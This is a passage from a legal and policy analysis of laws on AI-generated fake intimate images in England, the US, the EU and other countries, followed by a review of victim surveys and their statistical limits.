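Section 66G allows general consent as well as consent to a particular image, so someone who models could agree in advance to a series of edits. Whether a belief in consent is reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to check. SWGfL explains that thinking the person would be fine with it is not enough. A court can hear from the person in the picture and read earlier messages, whereas an image tool has only the user's assurance.

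Section 66F makes it an offence to request a fake intimate image without consent, or to ask for particular details in one. The requester is guilty even if nobody makes the image, and regardless of where in the world the person they asked is. The section covers requests directed to a person and those made available to people generally. A public post asking Grok to undress someone appears to fit the second description. A private prompt to an image editor fits less easily, because software is not a person, though the company running it is one in law. This may matter little if courts regard the user as the creator of what the tool produces. One of SWGfL's examples of creation is someone using AI to make a fake nude of a colleague.

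If the request offence does apply to a prompt, a tool's refusal protects the person in the photo without undoing the user's crime.

Defendants have a defence under either section if they prove that they had a reasonable excuse. Parliament did not list any excuses for creating a fake. The Law Commission's suggested list for taking or sharing intimate images covered criminal investigations, legal proceedings, genuine medical, scientific or educational purposes, and the public interest. It didn't mention art or humour. McGlynn and Toparlak oppose an artistic defence because they think it would be very hard to refute. Someone who made a photorealistic sexual satire of a politician would therefore have to rely on a defence whose limits are unknown. By February 2028, the government must publish a review of how the defence works.

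Minor offences must usually be prosecuted within six months, but section 66H gives prosecutors up to three years from the offence, provided they act within six months of receiving enough evidence. If the ex-partner finds the hidden picture four years after the user made it, the user can no longer be prosecuted for making it.

### Bikinis and transparent clothing

A person in an ordinary bikini probably doesn't count as being in an intimate state. The rule about underwear does not obviously apply to swimwear, and the rule about obscured body parts excludes clothing that the person is wearing. A bikini does leave part of the breasts or buttocks bare, which would bring the picture within section 66D(5), but section 66D(8) excludes such pictures because people ordinarily see bikinis in public, at beaches and swimming pools.

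The Law Commission's wording might well have led to the opposite result. Its definition covered anyone about as exposed as they would be in underwear, with an exception for things ordinarily seen on a public street, where few people wear bikinis. Parliament dropped the comparison with underwear and replaced the reference to a public street with "in public".

A prosecutor could argue that people don't ordinarily see a woman in a bikini at her office desk. This argument would probably fail, because the exception seems to concern the kind of thing shown and not the setting, but the text doesn't rule it out. The edit is more clearly criminal if it also puts the woman in a pose that a reasonable person would consider sexual. A bikini that covers almost nothing may also fall outside the exception, because people may not ordinarily see one in public.

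A picture of someone in transparent clothing counts as intimate if the genitals, buttocks or breasts are visible through the clothing. That includes a transparent dress and the transparent bikinis that Grok users asked for. A transparent dress that reveals underwear is a harder case, because the underwear is not the only thing covering the woman. A defendant could argue that the dress makes the picture lawful, though that would be an odd result.

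Under these rules, editing a photo to put a stranger in a bra and knickers is an offence, but putting her in a bikini that covers exactly as much skin probably isn't. The distinction makes sense for real photos, since a woman who wears a bikini on a beach has chosen to be seen that way, but it makes much less sense for edits, where she chose neither garment. The law also differs from public opinion, since most people in YouGov's polls opposed both kinds of edit.

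### The nine test edits under the statute

The answers below assume that everyone shown is an adult who has not consented, and that the user has no reasonable excuse. They are the same for creating the image and for sharing it.

| Edit | Is it an offence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New background for a colleague's portrait | No | It shows no intimate state |
| Oneself in a bikini | No | The image must be of another person |
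| A stranger in a bikini | Probably not | People ordinarily see bikinis in public |
| A stranger's dress made transparent | Yes, if it reveals genitals, buttocks or breasts | Section 66D(6) covers transparent clothing |
| An ex-partner's clothes removed | Yes | It shows newly exposed parts of the body |
| A sexual cartoon of a politician | No | It does not look like a photograph |
| A photorealistic politician in a clown costume | No | It shows no intimate state |
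| Weight or bruises added to a classmate | No | It shows no intimate state |
| A woman's headscarf removed | No | Hair is not on the list |

These sections clearly cover only two of the nine edits. Other offences, such as harassment, could apply to someone who sends the bruised picture to the classmate. The remaining edits may still be harmful. The Law Commission described some of the conduct it left out as wrongful, but not wrongful enough for the criminal law, so a company can reasonably refuse to make edits that Parliament has not banned.

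It will also refuse some lawful edits. Making a woman's dress transparent in a photo is legal if she agrees, but a tool that can't verify her agreement must either refuse the edit even when she has agreed or trust anyone who claims she has.

### New rules for tools and platforms

Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for generating fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A company's directors can also be guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes the measure as a ban on nudification tools.

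ClothOff is an easy case. A general-purpose editor that can also undress people is harder, since few people would call it a tool for that use. The answer might change if its maker advertised the feature, or knew that users relied on it and did nothing. The Act provides a defence for anyone who took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use, so a working refusal policy now helps the company legally. It is unclear how the Act applies to a model that people run on their own computers with no filter, like the local version of Qwen that Yang and colleagues tested, because its developer can't refuse requests after release.

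Schedule 13 of the same Act extends the law to a kind of picture that the Law Commission had excluded. It creates an offence of sharing, without the consent of the person shown, a photo that has, or appears to have, semen on it. This would cover posting a clothed portrait edited to add semen. The schedule was not yet in force in late July 2026.

The Act also gives platforms 48 hours from a report to remove an intimate image shared without consent, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) adds that executives could face prison if they have no reasonable excuse for ignoring an order from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, to remove such an image. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate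 images and deepfakes.

### Ofcom's investigation and the Asato claim

Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January 2026, after widespread reports that people were using Grok there to make and share images that might amount to intimate image abuse. It is examining whether the company behind X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and took proportionate measures against it (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). The investigation was still open at the start of December, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out its case against the company. It aimed to publish an update before the end of the year.

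In October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography behind X's age gates, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom made no finding on the duties to protect children and said it might return to them. If it finds that X broke the rules, it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

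The definitions above could matter a good deal to the result of Ofcom's investigation into X. When it began, sharing a fake intimate image was already an offence, though creating one was not, and Grok posted its pictures publicly. Pictures of women in ordinary bikinis probably weren't intimate images in law, however much they upset the women, so pictures with transparent bikinis or more explicit content are likely to carry more weight. The Online Safety Act excludes the provider of a service through which somebody shares a picture from the sharing offence, but Ofcom does not have to show that X itself committed that offence.

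The MP Jess Asato has instead made a claim against xAI. McGlynn and Toparlak had argued that victims should be able to seek compensation in the civil courts, as well as orders requiring perpetrators and platforms to delete the material. Asato's claim raises the question of what the company that built the tool owes the person in the picture, which neither Ofcom's case nor the prosecution of a user would settle.

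## United States, European Union and other laws on fakes of real people

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, applies to people who publish a fake nude of a real person, such as an ex-partner, or threaten to. Federal law does not punish someone who makes such a picture and keeps it private. A European Union ban on tools that make these images has applied since 2 December 2026, and South Korea punishes people even for watching them. These laws use the same few criteria as English law but combine them differently.

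### The American test of realism

The TAKE IT DOWN Act calls a fake intimate image a "digital forgery". The term covers images made or altered by technological means that show a recognisable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, a woman's uncovered nipple, or sexual conduct. The image must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole.

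The American definition is stricter than the English test. It excludes the photorealistic nude of a politician riding a dragon, which passes the English test, because no reasonable person would take that picture for a real one. A visible "AI-generated" label might also put a picture outside the American definition, since the picture is judged as a whole, label included. The DEFIANCE Act, a separate Senate bill to let victims sue, covers fakes whether or not they are labelled.

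The test presumably concerns how a picture looks, not whether the viewer knows it is fake. Otherwise it would become legal to keep sharing a fake as soon as a news report debunked it. Under a test of appearance, the video of Rana Ayyub might still count even though few people believed it, but a crude fake would not, however much abuse it attracted.

The short list of body parts leaves out bare buttocks and anything that underwear or a bikini covers, so an edit that puts a stranger in a bikini falls well outside it. If an edit makes a stranger's dress transparent, a court would have to decide whether a nipple visible through the fabric is "uncovered", a question that the English statute settles in its text.

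### Harm, intent and public concern

Knowingly publishing a digital forgery of an adult online is a crime only if all of these conditions hold:

- the person shown did not consent to its publication
- it does not depict something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

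A user who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke can be guilty if the colleague is harmed, because either intent to harm or actual harm is enough. But prosecutors have to prove one of these, which England's basic sharing offence does not require.

The condition about voluntary exposure makes sense for real photos, such as a picture taken at a nude beach, but it is harder to apply to fakes. Someone who made a fake of an actress who had once appeared nude in a film could argue that she had already exposed what the fake depicts, although she never agreed to the fake itself. The Act also does not define "public concern", and it seems odd to apply that term to a sex act that never happened.

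The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor. In April 2026, an Ohio man became the first person convicted under the Act. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries and to other charges, including cyberstalking, so no jury had to decide what "indistinguishable" or "public concern" means.

### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have also had to provide a process for reporting and removing intimate images posted without consent, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. The person shown sends a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that they did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection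 regulator, enforces this duty.

The duty applies mainly to services that host what users post, so it covers X but probably not a tool that returns an edited picture to one user. A platform that receives a request also knows that the person shown objects, which an image editor can't find out.

The main criticism is that platforms will remove too much. The Act protects a platform that takes down a lawful picture in good faith and sets no penalty for false requests. The criminal offence's conditions about harm and public concern don't apply to removal. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation therefore expect platforms to delete satire and journalism instead of investigating each complaint within two days. Trump told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigned for the criminal offence,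 opposed the removal rules.

### The European ban on tools

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added fake intimate images to the list of practices forbidden by the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The new Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The ban does not apply if the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that generation or manipulation.

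The regulation's recitals, which explain its provisions and guide courts without binding them, define realism by how credible the person's face, voice or body is. The setting does not matter, so the regulation covers the politician on the dragon, unlike the law in the United States. Recital 12 excludes cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a body.

The consent rule is also stricter than the English one. An English defendant can escape conviction by reasonably believing that the person consented, but Article 5 requires actual consent. Under the recital, the distributor of a tool intended to make intimate images of real people should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A general-purpose editor can avoid this by refusing all such requests.

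Article 5(1b), like the English rule on modified photos, exempts manipulation that does not increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the nature of a sexual act.

### What counts as an intimate part

Article 5 doesn't define "intimate parts". Recital 12 limits the ban to intimate parts, "notably the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts", along with nipples and areolae. The word "notably" suggests the list is incomplete, but the recital excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that reveal no intimate parts. It also excludes "try-on applications", which show customers how clothes would look on them, as long as they expose nothing intimate.

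The EU ban does not appear to cover editing a stranger into an ordinary bikini, but it might cover a thong, which would expose her buttocks. The EU text has no equivalent of the English rule on underwear, so it probably doesn't require a tool to refuse to put a stranger in a bra and knickers.

The transparent dress is again the difficult case. A breast visible through wet or sheer fabric is exposed in the ordinary sense, and a rule against increasing exposure would have little point if people could avoid it by adding a layer of mesh. But the EU did not spell this out, even though Grok users' requests for transparent bikinis had made the question obvious. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on how the ban works, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Until the final version appears, companies have to decide these cases themselves,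 and national authorities may disagree.

Some campaigners wanted the law to depend much less on which body parts an image shows. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, proposed that editing apps should obtain consent whenever they create content showing a real person, except for art and satire. That would cover the bikini, headscarf and bruised classmate edits without having to decide what is intimate. It would also require a colleague's consent before anyone replaced the background of their portrait, and most users would presumably give up or falsely claim to have it.

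### What a tool's maker must do

The ban applies to the maker of a tool in two situations. In the first, the tool is intended to produce the forbidden material, as ClothOff is. In the second, such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of a general tool, without significant technical modification, and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. Because the outcome must be reproducible, a single trick that nobody can repeat should not make an editor illegal.

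Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abusive users. Makers' measures must match the state of the art and must demonstrably prevent abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Makers therefore don't have to stop every fake, but the standard doesn't specify how much abuse they may miss. The ban also sets no limit on wrongful refusals, so a company worried about a fine has a reason to refuse more than it needs to.

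Models that people download are harder to deal with because their developers can't watch for abuse afterwards, though they can clean the data and train refusals before release. Under the recital, open-source distribution affects which corrective steps count as reasonable. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had argued that someone who strips out the safeguards should be liable instead of the original developer. That argument doesn't help a developer who releases an image model that has no safeguards and readily produces fake nudes.

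The ban also covers using a system, but only by a "deployer", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5* defines to exclude anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who uses AI at home to undress an ex-partner in a photo therefore does not break the AI Act, though national criminal law may punish them.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This is better evidence of the starting point than of whether the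 ban works.

### Platforms and the proceedings against X

The EU also regulates distribution, through the Digital Services Act. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Act fails because it depends on victims finding and reporting the material. The Act sets no fixed deadline for removal, unlike the American and British 48-hour rules. Its strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the images are on small sites that are often based offshore.

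Their evidence is an audit of the 720 members of the European Parliament. They searched 200 websites for each member's name and found 50 members, 46 of them women, in or associated with deepfake pornography. Live fake images existed for only eight members, all women. Another category covered 22 members whose biography or official portrait appeared on pages beside a link to a nudification tool. Those pages may support regulating tools better than the images do, since they offer visitors a way to make a fake of a named woman.

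X is large enough for the strongest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act to apply. In January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings to examine whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform in the EU, including the spread of manipulated sexually explicit images. The Act also requires very large platforms to consider effects on gender-based violence and users' wellbeing, so pictures of women in ordinary bikinis could matter more in the Commission's case than in Ofcom's, even if no individual picture broke a law.

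### Europe's minimum criminal standard

The EU deals with people who make and share fakes through Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, which requires member states to have certain offences in place by June 2027. Article 5(1)(b) covers producing or altering material "making it appear as though a person is engaged in sexually explicit activities" and then making it accessible to the public. It applies only if the person shown did not consent and the conduct is likely to cause them serious harm.

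This rule is much narrower than the AI Act's. The directive concerns material that could reach a number of people, so making a fake is not enough, and showing it to one friend probably isn't either. Harm need only be likely, so a court could convict without evidence that the victim actually suffered. But the harm must be "serious", so a defendant could argue that an unconvincing fake, or one that few people saw, does not qualify.

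The directive also leaves a gap for plain nudity. A fake picture of an ex-partner standing naked in a kitchen does not show sexually explicit activity. Another clause covers publishing images of a person's intimate parts, but a defendant could argue that the intimate parts in a fake are invented and so aren't the ex's. Article 5(1)(ba) covers both nudity and sexually explicit activity, so for now the EU bans selling tools that make fake nudes more clearly than it requires countries to punish people who post them.

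Member states can go further. In the Netherlands, producing or possessing a sexual image of someone without their knowledge or consent carries up to a year in prison, according to Bailie's (2026) comparison of laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*. In Ireland, distributing such an image carries up to seven years if the offender intended harm or was reckless about causing it.

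### Possession, humiliation and imitation

South Korea has one of the most comprehensive laws that Bailie describes. Making a sexually explicit deepfake carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching one carries up to three. Until October 2024, prosecutors had to prove that a maker intended to distribute the fake. Lawmakers removed that requirement after a wave of fakes of students and teachers circulated on Telegram.

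The Korean offence also defines sexual content by its effect. It covers editing someone's face, body or voice, against their will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. The law names no particular garment or body part, so a bikini edit might qualify. This avoids the English distinction between a bikini and identical underwear, but makes it harder to know in advance what is illegal. An image tool would have to predict how a Korean court would judge the picture.

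Australian federal law makes it a crime to send sexual material through a phone or internet service without consent. The offence covers altered pictures, and sending one to a single person is enough. Bailie reports a maximum of six years, rising to seven if the sender also created or altered the material. Making a fake and keeping it is not a federal crime, but making one is an offence in Victoria, New South Wales and South Australia. A federal court can also impose civil penalties in cases brought by eSafety, and in 2025 it ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women. Under the civil scheme, a picture of a woman without the headscarf she consistently wears can count as intimate.

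South Australia's new law covers more than sexual images. Its title refers to humiliating and degrading depictions as well as invasive ones, so it may cover a realistic picture of a classmate who appears to have been beaten. An edit that made the classmate look heavier would be less likely to qualify, unless a court thought it caused more than embarrassment.

Denmark has proposed dropping the sexual requirement. Its bill to amend copyright law would give people a right against the publication of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without their consent. The bill had not become law by late August 2026, when Bailie noted that people were still debating whether such rights were needed and whether they belonged in copyright law. It exempts caricature, satire and parody unless the imitation amounts to misinformation that seriously endangers others' rights or interests.

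This is close to the right to digital self-representation that de Ruiter proposed, limited to images that someone publishes. It would cover a realistic edit, posted online, that removes someone's headscarf or adds bruises to a classmate. A photorealistic edit of a politician in a clown costume would be lawful as satire, but the same edit of a neighbour might not be. The rule would also cover many edits that hurt nobody. That may be tolerable when nothing happens until someone complains, but an image tool that applied the same rule in advance would refuse them all.

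### Parody and free expression

In the United States, the constitutional limits on such laws begin with *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988). *Hustler* magazine had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The Supreme Court held that a public figure could not recover damages for the distress this caused without showing a false statement of fact, published with knowledge that it was false or reckless disregard for whether it was true. Nobody could have read the advertisement as a statement of fact. Similarly, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's offence covers a fake only if it is "indistinguishable" from a real picture. A sexual cartoon of a politician is therefore lawful, even if it distresses the politician as much as a convincing fake would.

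American courts have also resisted laws against non-sexual political fakes. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video of Kamala Harris, challenged California's law restricting deceptive AI content about candidates, and a federal judge struck it down in 2025. The clown edit would probably receive at least as much protection, since it makes no claim about what the politician said or did.

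Minnesota's law raises the newer question of banning a tool rather than a publication. It covers people identifiable from the image itself or from personal information displayed with it (Minnesota Legislature, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*). It prohibits access to nudification technology unless the software requires substantial technical or artistic skill from a human (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Nudification technology*). The exemption protects someone who makes a fake nude by hand in a photo editor, though the person shown suffers the same injury. The justification must be that easy-to-use tools produce many more fakes.

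Minnesota's ban on "nudified" photos exposes companies to a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the law was too broad and restricted speech because of its content, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to ask and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. An appeals court then temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That block does not settle whether the ban is constitutional.

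xAI has the better argument about overbreadth if the law stops consenting adults from editing pictures of themselves. It has a weaker one for the undressed ex-partner. Minnesota's own Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing real intimate images in 2020, accepting that protecting people from that harm was a compelling interest. The state can argue that a convincing fake does much the same damage, although a ban on the software also stops pictures that nobody would have shared.

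EU lawmakers tried to answer the objection in Recital 14 of the regulation. They accept that the ban interferes with free expression but defend it as narrow, because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people that increase nudity or explicitness without consent. Article 5(1)(ba) has no exception for parody, so it covers a photorealistic nude of a president even if it is satire. To avoid the ban, a satirist has to use a style that nobody could call realistic.

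Keren-Paz provisionally argues that even an obvious fake should sometimes lead to liability. In this view, any statement about a private subject intrudes, whether true or false. A person's naked body is private, so a fake picture of it invades privacy as a real one would, and labeling the picture as fake does not make the subject public.

The main example is a leaflet for a concert in Israel that circulated on Facebook in 2015. It showed the right-wing politician Ayelet Shaked half undressed, with her underwear around her shins and an armband resembling a swastika. Keren-Paz considers the armband a vile but fair attack because it concerned her politics. The nudity was unrelated to anything she had said and used her sex to humiliate her. By the same reasoning, a naked caricature of Trump would be fair comment, given his sexual behaviour.

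This relevance test separates satire from abuse better than a realism test does, but someone has to decide what a politician's conduct makes relevant. A judge can hear arguments about that, while an image tool would have to judge the joke from only a sentence and a photo. The evidence that obvious fakes damage people is also mixed. Keren-Paz cites a study in which people thought worse of a target after satire than after direct criticism, but that result also shows satire having its intended effect. Shaked became a minister a few months after the leaflet appeared.

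Keren-Paz is more lenient than English law about pictures that stay private, arguing that making a fake for one's own use expresses a fantasy and should be neither a crime nor a civil wrong. But Keren-Paz would hold the maker liable for the harm if the picture gets out, even by accident, and perhaps also if the person shown merely learns that it exists. This puts the risk on the maker without requiring anyone to police fantasies. However, it only compensates the victim afterwards, while a company that can refuse the edit can prevent the harm.

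The table compares what each law requires before it applies to a fake of an adult.

| Law | Sexual content? | Must look real? | Must someone share it? | Intent or harm? | Lack of consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal offence | Yes, nudity or sexual conduct | Yes, indistinguishable from a real image | Yes, or threaten to | Either one | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) | Yes, intimate parts or sexual activity | Yes, the person but not the setting | No | No | Yes |
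| EU Directive 2024/1385, due by June 2027 | Yes, sexual activity | It must appear to show the person | Yes, with the public | Likely serious harm | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes, broadly defined | No express test | No | No | Yes |
| Australia, federal offence | Yes | No express test | Yes, with anyone | Knowledge or recklessness about consent | Yes |
| Denmark, proposed | No | Yes | Yes, with the public | No | Yes |

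## Surveys of people targeted by fake intimate images

In the largest international survey on the subject, 2.2% of adults said someone had made a pornographic deepfake of them, shared one or threatened to. Figures from other surveys range from about 1% to 36%, largely because the researchers asked different questions of different people. Many victims of image-based sexual abuse say it harmed their mental health. A refusal policy depends on which edits hurt people most, but none of these researchers compared victims of fakes with victims of real images, or the harm from a fake nude with the harm from a fake bikini photo.

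### How many people say it happened to them

The 2.2% figure comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google and several universities. The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults for it in mid-2023, in ten countries including the United States, Mexico, Poland and South Korea. In the survey, 1.2% said someone had created a deepfake of them, 1.3% said someone had posted or sent one, and 1.2% said someone had threatened to. The three groups overlap.

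Respondents first said whether anyone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. Those who said yes were then asked whether the material included a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. The 2.2% therefore leaves out people who weren't sure and people whose fakes were all still pictures, which are what an AI image editor produces.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports answers to the broader first question from the same survey. Eight per cent said someone had made an altered nude or sexual image of them, nearly seven times the 1.2% who reported the creation of a deepfake video. Some of the difference must be AI-made photos and some must be cut-and-paste edits made in ordinary photo software, but nobody can tell how much of each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) wrongly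 gives the 2.2% as the share of people who said someone had generated such images of them. That figure includes people who only received a threat and omits still photos.

Results vary even more among surveys of teenagers. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and 6% said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) found a rate of 36.3% among 557 Americans aged 13 to 17. Age doesn't explain the gap, since Thorn's rate for teenagers alone was also about 6%.

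Steel's recruitment method probably explains more. The survey company showed a consent form, with the questions attached, to 9,098 parents, and 967 agreed. Parents may have been readier to agree if the family had already come across nudification apps. Also, 264 of the 936 teenagers who went on to the survey gave an age outside the target range, even though the company had chosen them from a panel using information from their parents. Steel excluded them, but so many wrong ages make it doubtful that everyone who remained answered carefully. More than half of the final sample said they had made a fake nude themselves. These problems make it hard to treat 36% as a national rate.

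Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. Of these, 6.4% had had sexual images of themselves shared without consent, and 26% of that group said AI was involved. That is about 1.7% of the whole sample, or roughly 30 people. Some of their images may have been real, because the question counted any use of AI, including chatbots and altered voices.

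Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted abuse disproportionately targets boys, but this is weakly supported because the difference is only about five people. Among those whose images someone had shared, 37.5% of boys reported AI involvement, compared with 19.7% of girls. But more girls had images shared, so the gap is smaller among everyone surveyed, at about 1.9% of boys (approximately 18) and 1.5% of girls (approximately 13).

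Questions about acquaintances produce much higher numbers. Fowler, in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*, reports that nearly one in five of 1,314 American teenagers had made sexualized AI images or knew someone who had. This figure helps show how familiar teenagers are with fakes, but it is a poor measure of how many victims there are, because hundreds of students can answer yes after hearing about the same fake at their school.

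*Tipping Point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a report for UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, covers more than 640 journalists, activists and other women in public roles in 119 countries. According to UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026), 12% had had personal images shared without their consent, including intimate ones, and 6% had been victims of deepfakes. Here too, the figure depends on the wording. Quinn, reporting on an earlier brief from the same survey, gives 24% for threats that AI had amplified. The sample averages about five women per country, too few for national comparisons, and 6% of it is only about 38 women.

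Incogni, a company that removes people's personal data from the web, ran a much larger survey with the National Organization for Women. Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026) covers 10,000 American women. About 1% reported deepfakes or similar AI-enabled abuse, such as impersonation. Incogni defined deepfakes as AI content that shows people "in unfavorable ways", so a non-sexual picture could count.

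| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Share who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, first paper | 16,693 adults in 10 countries | Pornographic deepfake videos that someone made, shared or threatened to share | 2.2% |
| Umbach and colleagues, second paper | The same adults | Any altered nude or sexual image that someone made | 8.0% |
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Deepfake nudes that someone made | 6% |
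| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | Naked AI images that someone made without consent | 36.3% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | 1,894 Australians aged 16–18 | Sexual images that someone shared, with any use of AI | About 1.7% |
| Posetti and colleagues | Over 640 women in public roles | Deepfakes or manipulated images | 6% |
| Incogni | 10,000 American women | AI content showing people unfavourably, sexual or not | About 1% |

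### Margins of error and careless answers

Suppose a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen adults finds that 20 of them, or 2%, have been targeted. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of people surveyed. For this survey, it is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 1.1% and 2.9%. If the same survey found 3% a year later, the rise could easily be due to chance.

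A larger sample narrows the margin of error, but by less than the formula suggests. For 16,693 people and a rate of 2.2%, the formula gives a margin of about 0.2 points. Umbach and colleagues report a range of 1.8% to 2.6%, a margin of 0.4 points. Their sample wasn't a simple random one, and they weighted it by each country's population, so an American's answer counts for far more than a Dane's. Their estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 5,000 people.

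Careless answers are a bigger problem, and the formula doesn't account for them. Suppose 1% of people have been targeted, and 1% of everyone else ticks "yes" by mistake or as a joke. Among 10,000 respondents, there would be 100 real victims and 99 false ones. The survey would give a rate of about 2%, about twice the true rate. The same carelessness would hardly matter for something that had happened to a fifth of the population, because there would be 2,000 real cases and 80 false ones.

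Survey companies remove bots and people who answer too quickly, which reduces false reports of being targeted but doesn't eliminate them. False reports also distort the findings on harm, because those respondents' answers about how the incident affected them are meaningless.

### The harm that victims report

Umbach and colleagues report the most detailed figures on harm. In their second paper, 3,189 people who had experienced at least one kind of image-based sexual abuse answered questions about their most significant experience. Of these, 61.4% reported at least one harm, and 33.4% said the experience had damaged their mental health. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health, and twice as likely to say that the perpetrator had also abused them in other ways. Men more often said they were fine with what happened, or found it funny or flattering.

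The figures combine five kinds of abuse: secretly taking intimate images, altering them, stealing them, threatening to share them and sharing them. Altering was the least common, so real images probably account for most of the harm reported.

The 61.4% could be too high because respondents described only their worst incident, and most victims had experienced more than one kind of abuse. People who weren't bothered by an incident may also not think of it as abuse and so never mention it. The figure could also be too low, because people who have suffered badly may avoid a survey on the subject, as Umbach and colleagues point out in their first paper. An earlier study they cite, of 957 victims in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, found a similar split, with 61.1% reporting negative feelings and 38.9% neutral or positive ones.

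Another study they cite, by Ruvalcaba and Eaton, found that women who were victims of someone sharing their intimate images had significantly different psychological wellbeing from women who were not. It found no such difference among men. This fits Öhman and Mahr's view that it matters whether the person shown is a woman. The finding doesn't prove that the images caused the difference, because an abusive relationship could lead to both the images and the distress.

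Of the 82 victims in Thorn's survey, 84% used a safety tool or told someone, which is a rough guide to how seriously they took being targeted. Nearly half blocked the person responsible, and 34% told a parent or another trusted family member, although 62% of respondents who had never been victims expected that they would. With 82 people, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

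Davies reports in *'Virtual rape'* that more than 40% of the women in the UN survey had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, 19% had held back from speaking out at work, one in four had anxiety or depression, and 13% had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. These figures cover online violence of every kind, including threats and insults, and only 6% of the women had been shown in a deepfake. They therefore don't confirm Mahr's prediction that fakes will drive women out of public life.

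### Does harm depend on the kind of edit?

The philosophers disagree about whether realism, sharing or sexual content makes an edit worse. Victim surveys could in principle help settle this, but existing ones offer very little evidence on it.

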